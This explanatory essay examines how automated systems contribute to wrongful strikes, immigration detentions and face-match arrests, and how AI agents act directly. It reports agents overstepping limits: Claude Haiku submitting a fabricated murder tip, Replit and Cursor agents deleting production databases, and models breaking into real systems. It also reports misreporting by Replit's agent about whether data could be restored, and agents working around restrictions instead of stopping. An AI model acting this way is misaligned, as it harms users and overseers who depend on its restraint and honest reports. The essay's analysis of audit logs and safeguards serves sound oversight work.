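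Maven might have contributed to both increases. Its developers wanted to find more targets faster, and if it worked, one would expect more strikes. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain, and at times less than 10%. But the developers had first trained those models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the worst figures may not apply there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than more prominent wars, which suggests that the military would tolerate an immature system there.

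Airwars and The Intercept, which published the analysis together, give several other explanations. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, the military had needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration relaxed that rule, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the toll of each one, even without an algorithm.

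The dates make it even harder to isolate Maven's effect. Amnesty International found that the surge began in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived, and counted 34 strikes in the rest of that year, more than in the previous five years combined, according to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*. If Amnesty's and Airwars' counts are roughly comparable, about half of the strikes in the "before" column took place under the relaxed rules. Comparing the two columns therefore doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of either Maven or the rule change. A better test would compare April to December 2017 with the period that followed, though it would include very few strikes.

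The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept concedes that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible". The safest conclusion is the one in the article's summary, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the analysis does not support that claim.

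Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reports that US Africa Command claimed more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians. Amnesty published findings the same day alleging that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians. If a military counts no errors, it cannot calculate how often its software or its officers make them.

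### Lavender

Israel's Lavender is probably the best-known military AI system of this kind, but outsiders can inspect much less of its chain than they can at Minab. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine anonymously in 2024 that the army used Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants, and that reviewers spent only seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The army denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of such short reviews. Neither the officers nor the army provided records that outsiders could use to check their accounts.

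If the officers are right, reviewers could formally reject any name but had no time to do so, and whoever set the level of suspicion at which the system marked a person had already made the more important decisions. If the army is right, analysts assembled the case against each person themselves, and their review was a real check in the middle of the chain. The two accounts differ mainly in the share of names that passed human review. The army could measure that by having different analysts re-examine a random sample of approved names without seeing the original result.

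### Where each chain could have been stopped

Anyone with authority would have prevented this error by taking a fresh look at the school at Minab, and they had about nine years to do so. The steps known or likely to have taken place, including Maven's recommendation, the legal review and the final approval, all seem to have relied on the same database entry. The steps that would have brought in different evidence were missing or cut off. The analyst's note was in an unconnected tool, commanders bypassed the alerts, and the civilian-harm team had one member left. Correcting the entry would have been the most effective remedy, because every later step would then have used accurate information.

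At Barisha there was no old record to correct, and there were only minutes or less to act. Better software earlier in the chain would have helped only if it had supplied different information, such as where the car had come from. Otherwise the outcome depended on what the commander was willing to assume about an unknown vehicle. The near-certainty rule that the US had once applied in parts of Somalia governs that assumption. It requires evidence that the target is the right one, so it can stop a strike even when nobody has found an error.

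Individual strikes in Somalia and Gaza cannot be traced in this way, so we can compare only how much each military learned afterwards. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", more than whether a person or a machine decides. A check in phase six is too late to save the people already killed, but it happens before the next strike. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school at Minab (article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

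Accounts differ on what it did with that evidence. Cohen reports that Central Command completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the inquiry's findings, which reached Central Command in April, needed further work because the failures went back years. Another CNN source said both could have gone ahead at the same time. Sources also told CNN that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry had learned from interviews, although commanders who were still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes. By O'Connor's count, American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets within a month of the strike on the school. The number of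 those that came from entries as old as the one for Minab is not public.

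## How does a risk score or a face match lead to detention?

Unlike a fatal strike, a wrongful detention can be cut short. American detainees can have lawyers, who sometimes obtain an agency's data, so their cases reveal more of the chain of automated systems than most military strikes do.

### A risk tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it wants to deport. In many cases it can detain them until a judge decides, release them, or set a bond, which is money they lose if they miss a hearing. Since 2012 it has used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend one of these options. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) was the first publication to explain how the program works. The program relies on a 178-question interview, and staff must review the answers twice, according to The Daily Dot. A supervisor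 then makes the final decision, so the program is a decision-support system with an approval step, and the process is quite careful as formally designed.

The best evidence about the program comes from *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a lawsuit over ICE's New York office. Federal judge Alvin Hellerstein set out that evidence in May 2020. At first the program could recommend release, bond or detention, or leave the choice to a supervisor. The detainees' lawyers alleged that ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in mid-2017, leaving detention without bond as the only substantive recommendation.

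ICE spokesman Matthew Bourke confirmed part of this in 2018, when he told Reuters that the agency had removed "release" from the program's recommendations but that staff could override the program. BuzzFeed News quoted that passage when it requested the records. ICE also told The Daily Dot that the program could still recommend bond, which contradicts the lawyers. The disagreement hardly matters for New York, because the office there set a bond in only 4 of 6,901 cases after the change.

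The program went on rating each person's flight risk and danger even when it could no longer recommend release. David Hausman, then a doctoral student in political science, could therefore compare people with the same ratings before and after June 2017, using data that ICE had handed over in an earlier lawsuit:

| New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
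| All cases: released or given a bond | 29% of 13,532 | under 2% of about 6,800 |
| Cases rated low for both flight risk and danger: released or given a bond | 47% of 874 | 4% of 322 |

At the earlier rate, about 150 of the 322 low-risk people would have been released or granted bond, but only 12 were. This comparison may understate the change. In the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the detainees' lawyers say that ICE also altered the program in 2017 so that it classed longstanding residents as high risks. If so, a low rating had become harder to get, and the 322 were probably a safer group than the earlier 874. The earlier practice was not good either, since the office detained 53% of low-risk people without bond.

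ICE denied having a policy against release. It told the court that officers considered each person individually, and that 2,108 of the New York office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or a pending charge. Hellerstein replied that this could explain a sudden fall in releases only if the share of such arrests had risen sharply around 2017, but the record showed more arrests of people without a criminal background. He found that the detainees were likely to prove that the policy existed, and ordered the office not to apply stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017.

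It is harder to tell how much of this the software caused. If the office had a rule against release, it would have detained nearly everyone with the old program too, so the edit made no difference under the but-for test. If it had no such rule, as ICE insisted, the edit is one of the few remaining explanations for such a steep fall, and ICE's denial strengthens the case that the software was responsible. Other field offices presumably received the same edited program, so their release rates could separate its effect from that of a local rule.

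Officers could override the program's output. They overrode nearly 22% of its decisions in its first year, according to a Boing Boing (2018) account of a 2015 government review, and 7.6% after changes to the algorithm in 2014. The rate may have fallen because ICE changed the program to agree with officers, so the fall doesn't show that they had become more deferential. In the *Velesaca* case, ICE pointed out that its New York officers had been departing from the recommendations more often. But those officers released or set a bond for only 113 people after June 2017, so very few of the departures can have helped the person in custody.

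José Velesaca, one of the suit's two named plaintiffs, learned on the day of his arrest that ICE would not set a bond and that he could ask an immigration judge to review this decision. ICE's description of the notice doesn't mention a risk rating or any reason. He first appeared before a judge after 25 days and had his bond hearing after 34. The judge refused bond because of his drink-driving convictions, so his detention may not have been wrongful. The other plaintiff, Abraham Uzategui, first saw a judge after 14 days and then had until day 51 to prepare a bond application with a lawyer. The complaint alleged that about 40% of detainees won release on bond once they had a full hearing. The review freed those people, but it came weeks or months late, and Hellerstein held that it could not make up for the time already lost.

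### Tools that find people and name them

ICE uses its newer tools before anyone is in custody. Palantir's ELITE shows people whom ICE might deport on a map, with a dossier on each and a "confidence score" for the person's current address, as 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported in January 2026. ICE uses it to find places where many such people may be living. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department, including data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, answered questions from Fortune (2026) about how ICE uses the tool.

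The score is about an address, so even a very high one is no evidence that the person living there is deportable or would flee. An officer in a hurry could easily mistake it for the strength of the case. Biometric Update reported that ICE agents in Oregon testified that they had used ELITE in their operations. In February 2026, federal judge Mustafa Kasubhai ruled that agents there must stop making warrantless arrests unless the person is likely to escape (Rush, *ICE agents can’t make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there’s a risk*, 2026). His opinion described officers "casting dragnets" over towns where they believed farm workers lived.

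If a map leads officers to an apartment block, they may arrest somebody there who was never on the map. The output was then a cause of the arrest, perhaps a but-for cause, yet there is no score or dossier in that person's name for a lawyer to challenge. The legal check is the officer's own judgement, on the spot, of whether the person is likely to escape. The Oregon case was about officers who allegedly did not make that judgement.

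Mobile Fortify, a phone app that ICE has reportedly used since May 2025, matches a face to a name and an immigration status. In Oregon that autumn, it returned two different wrong names for the same detained woman, according to an official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The second scan accidentally served as a useful check, because the conflicting names showed that at least one was wrong, which a single scan would not have revealed.

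ICE has told lawmakers that the app's result is "definitive" and outranks a birth certificate. An officer who follows that advice disregards the independent evidence that a wrongly identified citizen is most likely to have. We can't estimate an error rate from one misidentification, and the app may be right nearly always. But if officers treat its answers as final, their review will catch almost none of its errors.

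### From a list of faces to a cell

Police in American cities usually describe a face match as a lead, which detectives have to confirm. The software turns the face in a picture into a set of numbers and uses them to find the most similar faces in a database of licence photos, mugshots or internet images. It can return a ranked list of candidates even if the culprit isn't in the database. A detective picks a candidate and may show a witness that person's photo among several others. If the witness chooses it, the detective swears a statement and asks a judge for a warrant.

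*Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (Kashmir Hill, New York Times, 2020) describes the case of Robert Williams, who went through all of these steps in Detroit. A thief stole watches from a shop in 2018, and a search using a still from the shop's camera led to Williams's driving-licence photo. A detective put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a woman who worked for the shop's security contractor. She picked Williams, but she had only seen the theft on video. Police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

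The contractor compared the same video with the same man's face, as the software had already done, so the line-up was only nominally a second source of evidence. Her choice would have been weak evidence even if she had seen the thief in person. A witness who picks one of six photos at random will pick the suspect one time in six, but here the software had selected the suspect because he resembled the thief, so a witness was likely to pick him whether or not he was guilty. A wrong match by the software therefore makes a wrong identification in the line-up more likely.

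Detroit's police chief blamed sloppy detective work. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people on a face match alone, or on a line-up that followed directly from one. The year before, Detroit police had arrested Porcha Woodruff over a carjacking, partly because of a face match. She was eight months pregnant and spent 10 hours in jail. A judge dismissed her lawsuit, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025).

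### Angela Lipps and the photo on the fake ID

The fullest public account from 2026 is about Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. A woman had been defrauding banks around Fargo, North Dakota, with a fake ID. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had a similar case, ran the photo on the ID through face-recognition software. According to A&E (2026), the software was Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures, many from the internet. It matched the photo to a picture of Lipps on social media.

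West Fargo's detectives gave her name to Fargo's detectives, who had asked for it. The Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the banks' surveillance images, which show the person who committed the fraud. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, pointed out in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that a fraudster may not be the person pictured on her fake ID.

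The software may therefore have made no mistake. If the fraudster had put a photo of Lipps on the card, the match was correct. The detectives misinterpreted it, much as at Barisha, where a correct detection of a car led to an attack on farm workers. West Fargo might have prevented all that followed by adding a line to its message stating which image it had searched.

West Fargo's own detectives were more cautious about the match. The department told MPR News that it lacked the evidence to charge anyone in its case. Fargo police had the same lead secondhand and got a warrant. According to Lipps's complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she differed from the woman in the surveillance footage in build, facial features and tattoos, and had never been to North Dakota. If so, a detective could have stopped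 the case in minutes by comparing her photo with the footage. The judge who issued the warrant was less able to stop it, since judges normally have to rely on what the police submit.

US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, where a court set a $100,000 bond that she couldn't pay. Gadget Review's *AI’s Latest Victim* dates her first interview to 19 December, 158 days after her arrest. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Anyone who had asked for those records in July could have ended the case then.

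She had been in custody for 163 days, and it isn't clear that the face match caused all of that detention. According to her complaint, a Tennessee court was dealing with alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter during the months she was held there. Without the Fargo warrant she would presumably not have been arrested that day, but Tennessee might have jailed her at some point anyway. Fargo's lawyers could use this to argue for lower damages. That argument doesn't apply to the final weeks in North Dakota, for which nobody has offered another cause.

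Fargo's account of its role has changed. In March 2026 its police said they had used the right safeguards. A week later Zibolski apologised for the effect on the community's trust, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He also banned the use of other departments' face recognition and announced training. Lipps, who says she lost her home and car while in jail, sued the city and a detective in September for $10 million. The city now denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

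In another suit, Robert Dillon, a crabber from Florida, says that police used a false match to get a warrant while concealing evidence that he couldn't have committed the crime, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). If a court agrees, a better algorithm would have spared Dillon, but police could still have used a false match against someone else in the same way.

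The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, has counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests after face matches. That number can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody publishes how many searches led to arrests and the list can include only people who proved their innocence and whose story came out. An innocent person with no bank records for the day in question might have pleaded guilty and been left out. The list also omits people who did commit the crime, and police have surely found many of them with the software.

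### One week in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, in north-western China, the authorities have used a similar chain on a far larger scale, mainly against Uyghurs and other Muslims. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phone searches and home visits, and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used with the platform to receive tasks and report back on them, and published its findings in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Behaviour that could attract attention included using too much electricity and avoiding the front door.

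*China Cables* (2019), published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, includes a leaked bulletin covering 19 to 25 June 2017. That week the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps, and placing another 706 in criminal detention.

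Officials did not necessarily overrule the platform in the remaining third of cases, which involved 8,023 people. Some of those people may have been abroad or impossible to find, and officials may have detained others later. Nobody can calculate how many of the 24,412 were flagged in error, because that would require an offence that each person had either committed or not. If the rule is that avoiding one's front door is suspicious, the platform can apply it without error and still send thousands of people to camps for lawful behaviour, so more careful review of each name would not have helped them much.

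China's embassy in London called the leaked documents a fabrication, and the Chinese government has said the camps were vocational training centres meant to prevent terrorism. Experts who examined the documents for the consortium judged them authentic.

### Who could refuse, and how soon it helped

| | ICE in New York | Face-match arrests | Xinjiang platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could officials depart from the output? | Yes, a supervisor decided | Yes, the match was only a lead | Officials investigated the names, but their real freedom is unclear |
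| How often did they? | Nationally 22% at first, later 7.6%; after June 2017, New York released or bonded under 2% | Nobody publishes a count | In at most a third of cases in one week |
| What did the person learn? | That ICE would set no bond, and that a judge could review this | The criminal charge, and sometimes the match | Often very little |
| How long before a way out? | 34 days to a bond hearing for Velesaca | 10 hours for Woodruff, 30 for Williams, 163 days for Lipps | A leaked camp manual set a minimum of one year |

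The percentages in the second row are not comparable because New York's officers were deciding about people already under arrest, while Xinjiang's officials started with names that a computer had produced. An override in New York could also mean that an officer detained someone whom the program had recommended releasing.

In all three chains, officials had at least some formal power to reject the output, but that protected few people once their superiors wanted detentions or their colleagues had stopped asking questions. In the American cases, evidence from outside the chain freed people, but somebody had to be allowed to present it. Lipps needed a lawyer and her bank statements. The case against Williams began to weaken when he held the picture of the thief next to his own face, which he could do only because detectives had shown it to him. People can't point out that a match or a score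 is wrong if they never learn that it was used. According to Human Rights Watch, people whom police took in for questioning in Xinjiang had no right to a lawyer, so they would have had no way to present such evidence.

Changing the rule behind many detentions has taken far longer than freeing any one of these Americans. After Hellerstein's order, the detainees' lawyers told the court that ICE was still using the altered program. The two sides settled in 2022, and ICE agreed to consider release in every case the settlement covered, document each assessment and train its officers. But between January 2024 and February 2025, the New York office released one person and offered bond to none, a detention rate of 99.8%, according to the lawyers' figures in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported: ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect*. One release at that rate implies roughly 500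 people in total. Most of those months fell under President Biden, so the practice had continued through an injunction and two changes of administration.

The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that a judge has since ordered ICE to draw up a plan for complying with the settlement. The order also extends the lawyers' monitoring, which was due to end after three years, by one day for every day that ICE fails to comply.

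## What changes when software agents carry out the steps themselves?

People still had to carry out the strikes and detentions described above, but an agent can take the last step itself. Suppose the manager of a city archive asks an agent to free up space on a server. The agent finds that old project folders take up most of the space, so it calls a tool that deletes files, and the tool passes the command to the outside company that stores them. *Auditable Agents* describes this kind of chain as going from user to agent to skill to tool to service, perhaps with a human approval step along the way. A skill is a package of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

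The bail model only produced a score, but the archive agent issues the command to delete a folder, and the storage company's computers will carry it out if the agent has permission. Most tools and services don't check whether an authorised command is a good idea, so their pass rate for a mistaken one is close to 1. The steps can also follow one another within seconds, so a manager watching the screen may not see the deletion until it is complete. One agent may also instruct another, which may have no information about the user's original request.

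### A murder tip from a witness who did not exist

In July 2026 an AI agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page described the murder and had a form for tips. The model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But in Anthropic's words, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they "did not rule out form submissions".

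The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Police records give the time of submission as 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

The website's spam filter and the police centre that vets tips could still have stopped the tip. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the website marked it as spam, so it never reached the centre. Nobody has explained why the site marked it, and one success is weak evidence of how many false tips the filter lets through. Because the filter worked, the police could discard the tip before any investigator had acted on it. A tip this vague could hardly have led to an arrest by itself, but it might still have done damage if detectives already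 had a suspect, because it gave no description that could rule that person out.

Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, or on 8 October according to a note in its report. The police had known nothing about it until then and called the delay "unacceptable", with good reason. If the tip had helped to put someone in jail the day after the submission, that person would have spent more than eleven weeks there before the police learned that there was no witness.

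Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. If so, the people who designed the test had the best chance to prevent the tip, because they chose to let a model practise on live websites and wrote instructions that didn't mention forms. Anthropic has since shut down that test and added a validation step for future ones.

### Two databases that came back

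Agents have also deleted data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. By his account he had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

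In April 2026, Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported that an agent had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running a Claude model, was supposed to be doing a routine job in a test environment. It sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, using a credential that allowed far more than the job required. Railway stored the backups Crane relied on in the same volume as the database, so the command deleted them too. His newest copy elsewhere was about three months old. Railway later restored the data from its own emergency backups.

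Both losses were reversible because somebody had kept a copy that the agent's command did not touch, although neither owner knew at first that the copy would work. Crane could not have restored his data without Railway's help, so his case did not meet Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration. Until the data was restored, his customers had to run their businesses without their recent bookings, and no backup could undo that disruption. Neither chain offered a real chance to stop the deletion once the agent had sent the command.

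### What a log has to contain

Lemkin and Crane each knew which agent had deleted the data. That is harder to establish when one agent instructs another. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of an agent that hands a task to a second one, which uses an outside company's skill to fetch sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's request but not that the first agent started the task.

The paper proposes two measures of this problem. *Attribution completeness* is the fraction of relevant actions for which an auditor can identify every party from the log, from the one that carried out the action back to the one that first requested it. *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of parties the auditor can identify per action, counting back from the one that carried it out until the first gap.

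Suppose the archive has two agents, a planner that talks to the manager and a cleaner that takes instructions from the planner. Their log for one afternoon might look like this:

| Time | Action | Executor | Instructed by | Parties recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:01 | List all folders | Planner | Manager | 2 of 2 |
| 14:02:03 | Measure their sizes | Planner | Manager | 2 of 2 |
| 14:02:07 | Open "Clients 2019" | Cleaner | (blank) | 1 of 3 |
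| 14:02:08 | Delete "Clients 2019" | Cleaner | (blank) | 1 of 3 |

Two of the four actions have a complete chain, so attribution completeness is 2/4 = 0.5. The attribution chain depth is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5, and a perfect log would give 2.5. If the last two rows had included the planner but not the manager, the depth would be 2 and completeness would still be 0.5.

Neither number shows that the deletion, the only action anybody will ask about, is among those with a gap. An investigator reading this log would probably blame the cleaner. But the planner may have told the cleaner to delete that folder, or the manager may have told the planner to remove everything older than 2020. Calculating the two measures also requires already knowing the true chain, so they are more useful for testing a logging system in advance than for investigating an accident.

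A log needs to record the details and context of an agent's actions, not only their names. If it records that an agent queried a database but omits the query itself, nobody can reconstruct what the agent learned. If it shows an email but omits that a filter blocked an earlier version, an auditor can't tell whether the email was an ordinary message or a second attempt to get round the filter's rule. And if it has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent broke a rule requiring one.

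The record also has to be trustworthy. *Auditable Agents* ranks logs on four levels, from logs that anyone with access can edit unnoticed to logs with digital signatures that outsiders can verify. Signing a log after an accident doesn't help much, because the signature can't prove that nobody changed the entries before it was added.

Such records seem quick to produce. Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed entry, which took a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But Aegis reliably records only which agent made the call and in which session, so it would leave the same blanks as the archive's log.

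Somebody must also search the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff came across that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as severe. Anthropic published the assessment on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it discovered the Philadelphia tip.

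### Calculating who was responsible

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) try to combine a trustworthy log with an automatic way to determine who caused what. In their system, every agent signs each message it sends and lists the earlier messages it is acting on. The cleaner's delete command would therefore have to cite the planner's instruction, which is missing from the archive's log. At regular intervals, the system calculates a short code from all the messages. The software vendor, the operator and the insurer each keep this code, so if anyone later alters a message, the messages will no longer match the code.

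When something goes wrong, Audita first discards pre-empted commands, such as a second delete command that arrived after the folder had gone. It then assigns the remaining parties a degree of responsibility, using Chockler and Halpern's measure. Before reporting a cause, it reruns the episode without that cause to check that the harm disappears or at least becomes less likely. It reports separately whether each party had a duty, whether the party breached it, whether the party contributed to the harm, and how bad the harm was. It also labels any agent that faithfully passed on somebody else's instruction as having done so.

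Du and Chen tested this on teams of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems, with some faults inserted deliberately. In 138 of 145 failures, at least two agents were responsible: one that made a mistake, and one that was supposed to combine the answers properly and would have prevented the failure by doing so. A method that names a single culprit therefore gets nearly all of these failures at least partly wrong. Du and Chen measured each method's error as the total gap between the degrees of responsibility it reported and the true ones. The average error was 0.59 for a language model asked to find the culprit and 0.16 for the version of Audita that doesn't need to know the right answers. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, came fairly close at 0.22 and did better than Audita when the agents ran on the smallest model.

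Audita made no errors on simulated robot accidents modelled on 42 public accident records. This mainly shows that the program calculates what it is meant to, because the correct answers follow from the same theory of responsibility that it applies. The comparison with language models on 300 accidents that were nobody's fault is more informative. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, while the language models always blamed somebody, even though their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. These were open models a few generations old, and current ones may make this mistake less often.

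Du and Chen also forged entries in the records. The forgeries made an innocent party look guilty in all 450 trials with an unsigned log, but never changed the verdict with the signed log. Deleting entries did have an effect, but Audita then reported a range of possible degrees and flagged what was missing.

A dishonest agent with a valid signature is harder to deal with because it can make the harm it causes depend on an innocent agent's usual message, so that message becomes a real but-for cause. In all 600 trials of such attacks, the innocent agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1, but Audita never classified that agent as culpable because the agent had breached no duty.

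The verdict is therefore only as reliable as the list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability reversed in about 70% of cases. If Audita had been run on the Philadelphia tip with the model's written instructions as the list of duties, it would probably have reported that the model was involved but had breached none of them, because the instructions did not forbid forms. The report would have omitted the person who wrote the instructions unless the system had also recorded their messages.

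Audita has practical limits. It can rerun an episode exactly only if the operator controls the model and can fix every setting. Customers of a hosted model usually can't do this, so they would have to rely on repeated runs and statistics. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language models. Audita also can't detect influence that bypasses the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside that channel, Audita missed some responsibility but did not assign any wrongly. Computing time doubles with each additional candidate cause, so while eight candidates take about a second, thirty would take roughly 48 days. All of the tests used simulations or mathematics problems, and none involved physical robots or systems in commercial use.

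### Safeguards that match what can be undone

A perfect log would not have restored Crane's database. The safeguards that could have helped either limit what the agent can reach, delay the point after which its actions can't be undone, or give somebody a chance to stop the command before that point.

Narrow permissions are the simplest safeguard. An agent with a credential only for the test environment can't delete the production database, whatever it concludes about the task. Replit's separation of test and production databases works this way. But somebody has to decide in advance which permissions each job needs, and the agent will sometimes stop halfway because it was given too few.

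Backups and delays postpone the point at which a mistake becomes irreversible. A backup must be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access, or the same mistake can destroy both copies. With delayed deletion, the service hides the data at once but erases it only after, say, seven days. Railway introduced this for the command that had removed Crane's data. As with the storage company's thirty-day queue, the owner has to learn about the deletion before the delay ends. Delays work for emails and payments too, though people will accept only short ones. For some actions, such as an alarm call, any delay may be harmful.

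A preview shows what a command would do before it runs. For the archive, it might show that the command will erase 41,000 files, that someone last opened one of them yesterday, and that no other copy exists. The storage service should supply this information, because if the agent writes the preview, the manager is in the same position as the bail officer who saw only the score.

Confirmation relies on a person's limited attention. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, of which 970 only read data or are easy to undo, and each confirmation takes two minutes. Confirming every call would take more than 33 hours, so the manager would soon approve calls without reading them. Confirming only the other 30 would take one hour. The software that selects them will make some mistakes. *Auditable Agents* reports that Aegis, which can allow a call, block it or hold it for a person, wrongly stopped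 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate the manager would get about 12 unnecessary requests a day, which is tolerable. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in the test, but the researchers had selected the attacks themselves, and the test did not measure how well Aegis recognises an honest mistake that can't be undone.

### Actions that look harmless to the agent

All of this depends on recognising which actions are irreversible, and the agent is often badly placed to do so. Replit's agent wrongly described its own deletion of data as permanent. Mistaking a reversible action for an irreversible one is the safer error when deciding whether to act, but here it could have led Lemkin to give up on data he was able to restore.

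The opposite error, mistaking a real situation for an exercise, is more dangerous. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. An agent that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to treat any action as irreversible. Haiku's tip was similar in one respect, because the model apparently treated as an exercise what the police would have had to treat as evidence. Better judgement about consequences would not fully solve this problem, because the agents had wrong or incomplete information about their surroundings.

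The command itself often doesn't show whether its effects can be undone, either, because it looks the same whether or not last night's backup worked. Two steps that are harmless on their own can also cause a permanent loss when combined. For example, the planner might delete a spare copy because the original is safe, while the cleaner, working from a list made a minute earlier, deletes the original because there is a spare copy. Each agent's reasoning was sound when it checked, and a safeguard that reviews each command separately could approve both.

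For these reasons, the service that holds the data should classify how reversible an action is when it receives the command and, as in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, treat any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible. This will cause extra confirmations, and the service will still lack some relevant information. A police website can't detect that a tip is part of an exercise, and a mail server can't determine whether a recipient should see an attachment. The organisation that runs the agent has to supply that information, for instance by listing the outside addresses the agent is allowed to send to.

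The safeguard should also be outside the agent's control. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms and getting round restrictions to reach data behind a fee. The company calls most of it "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". An agent that does this may also work around a request for confirmation. If the rule exists only in the agent's instructions, nothing else will stop it, whereas a service that blocks any deletion the manager hasn't personally approved doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

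According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has built tools that blocked every case in the report when the company tested them. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that they would block new cases, since the company already knew what to look for. In the meantime, it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders even when a model is wrong about where it is, but it is possible only in tests, because an agent that answers a company's customer emails has to be able to send them.

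## Who is answerable under the law of war?

Audita assigned blame using a list of duties that Du and Chen gave it, and any judgement about a military strike also depends on which duties apply. Most of the duties for attacks in war come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never joined the treaty, but Just Security's analysis of the Minab strike treats the rules on choosing and verifying targets as customary law, which also binds states that haven't joined.

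### Duties before an attack

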